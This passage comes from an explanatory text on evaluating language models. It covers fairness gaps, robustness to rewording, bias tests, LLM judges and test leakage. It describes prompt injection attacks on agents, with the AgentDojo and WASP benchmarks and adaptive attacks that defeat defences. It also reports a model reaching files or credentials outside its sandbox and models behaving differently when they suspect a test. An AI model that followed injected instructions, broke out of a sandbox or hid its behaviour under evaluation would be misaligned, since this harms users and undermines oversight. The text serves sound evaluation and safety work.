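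Li and colleagues found that earlier studies had reported better results for language models partly because their test sets had equal numbers of people from each group and with each true outcome. The earlier example model, which approves 90% of people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, approves 60% of both groups if half of each would repay. In the real population, where 80% of green and 60% of purple applicants would repay, it approves 78% of green applicants and 66% of purple ones. In the study, moving from balanced to realistic test sets more than doubled the gaps in favourable predictions. A language model is therefore a poor replacement for an ordinary classifier at a bank whose data already fits in a table.

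### Wording, formatting and added text

Robustness tests for text replace the small box with changes that should preserve the meaning. Terragni describes about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 metamorphic relations. The models violated these relations 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% for single relations. In one case from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, GPT-4 correctly judged whether one sentence followed from another, but gave the wrong answer when the wording was paraphrased.

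*LLMORPH* (2026) reports that 0% to 70% of the violations its researchers checked by hand were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester should check a sample for each relation before trusting its violation count. Failures are also difficult to repair. A failed test of ordinary software can lead a programmer to a faulty line, but Terragni notes that the cause of a failure in a large language model may be spread over billions of parameters.

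Prompt formatting can matter as much as wording. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only details such as spacing and punctuation could shift one Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Models have improved greatly since, but when two models are compared using a single format, the result may still partly depend on which format was chosen.

Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, tested whether rewording biased questions makes a model more likely to give biased answers. They used 385 questions such as "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?" and counted an answer as biased if it picked a group or accepted the premise. The table shows the share of unbiased answers for three of the six models they tested.

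| Version of the question | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3% | 49.1% | 33.0% |
| Related sentence added in front | 33.8% | 34.0% | 27.3% |
| Attribute reversed ("less" for "more") | 52.7% | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Order of the groups swapped | 60.3% | 44.4% | 33.5% |

Across the six models and six kinds of rewording, 13 of 36 comparisons showed significantly more bias and one showed significantly less. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. Swapping the groups had no significant effect on any model, but adding a sentence often had a large effect. However, some of the added sentences were leading. GPT-4o mini declined to choose between men and women without the added sentence, but chose men when "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded" came before the question.

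### Text that carries hostile instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. If the bank's assistant reads a letter containing instructions addressed to it, it may follow them. This attack is called *prompt injection*, and it is most dangerous when the model is an agent that can send emails or move money.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known benchmark for such attacks. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email or online banking, and 629 security tests in which an attacker's text appears in something the agent reads. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, so no one has to interpret the agent's words. Testers need both results because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack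 but complete no tasks. The leading models of 2024 failed many of the tasks even without an attack, and the attacks succeeded in only some of the security tests.

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that use websites, also counts partly successful attacks. Attacks diverted agents at least partly in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". This protection disappears as agents become more capable, so a low rate of completed attacks on an old model doesn't imply a low rate on its successor.

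The success rate per attempt also understates the risk from someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

Like image classifiers with masked gradients, defences for large language models have looked secure until attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A good score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

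### Judges, leaked questions and suspicious models

Few tasks leave behind a bank balance that a program can check, so testers often have a second language model judge the answers. Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

r = s × v + f × (1 − v), which gives v = (r − f)/(s − f).

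If s is 95%, f is 3% and the judge flags 4% of answers, the true rate is only about 1.1%, and roughly three in four flagged answers are acceptable. The tester can estimate s and f by having people label a sample. Salimian and colleagues checked 420 of their 16,170 answers this way and agreed with their judge on 96.7%. The judging tasks were easy, such as deciding whether an answer picked one of two groups, so we can't assume the same accuracy on vaguer questions. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models under test. In a fairness test, the tester should hide names from the judge, because a judge whose verdicts depend on names could create a gap between groups even if the tested model treats them equally.

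Test questions can also leak into training data. Many fairness tests draw on public collections, including the one behind CAFFE's stereotypes, and a model may have learned the expected replies. Outsiders can rarely confirm this because membership inference on single texts is weak. Developers can train for a test without copying its questions. Salimian and colleagues trained models on 385 other questions that used the same templates and rewordings, which raised the share of unbiased answers from 54.7% to at least 88.9%. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise the format. A tester can write new questions in a different style and keep them private.

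A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed computer environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its output raised the possibility that it was being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

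If suspicion does change behaviour, tests can understate how often a model breaks a rule. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 80% of test runs but only 5% of real uses, the tester measures a rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use is about 9.6%. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test may miss some suspicious runs, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use.

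### Guarantees without a counterpart

Certified accuracy has no equivalent for rewordings that preserve a text's meaning. If each of 20 words in a letter has five possible synonyms, the letter has about 10¹⁴ versions. This set still leaves out most paraphrases, and some of its versions change the meaning. Verifiers can handle tiny transformers, or very small shifts in the numbers inside a larger one. None can prove that a leading language model will give the same recommendation for every faithful rewording of a letter.

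Proofs of individual fairness don't carry over either. FairQuant can cover every possible applicant because it divides a handful of attributes into boxes, but a letter has no fixed list of attributes. No test can assure the bank that poisoned training documents haven't left a backdoor in the model. Differential privacy applies to text, but only the developer can provide it, since it depends on how the model was trained.

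Sampling still works. The rule of three bounds the average failure rate on letters like those in the sample, provided the judge catches every failure and the model behaves during testing as it would in real use.

The bank can recover some of the stronger guarantees by using the language model only to copy the income, savings and requested amount from each letter into a form, and leaving the decision to a small classifier. A verifier can then check the classifier's decisions on every possible form. The bank still has to test the copying, but a clerk can tell whether a form is correct by comparing it with the letter.
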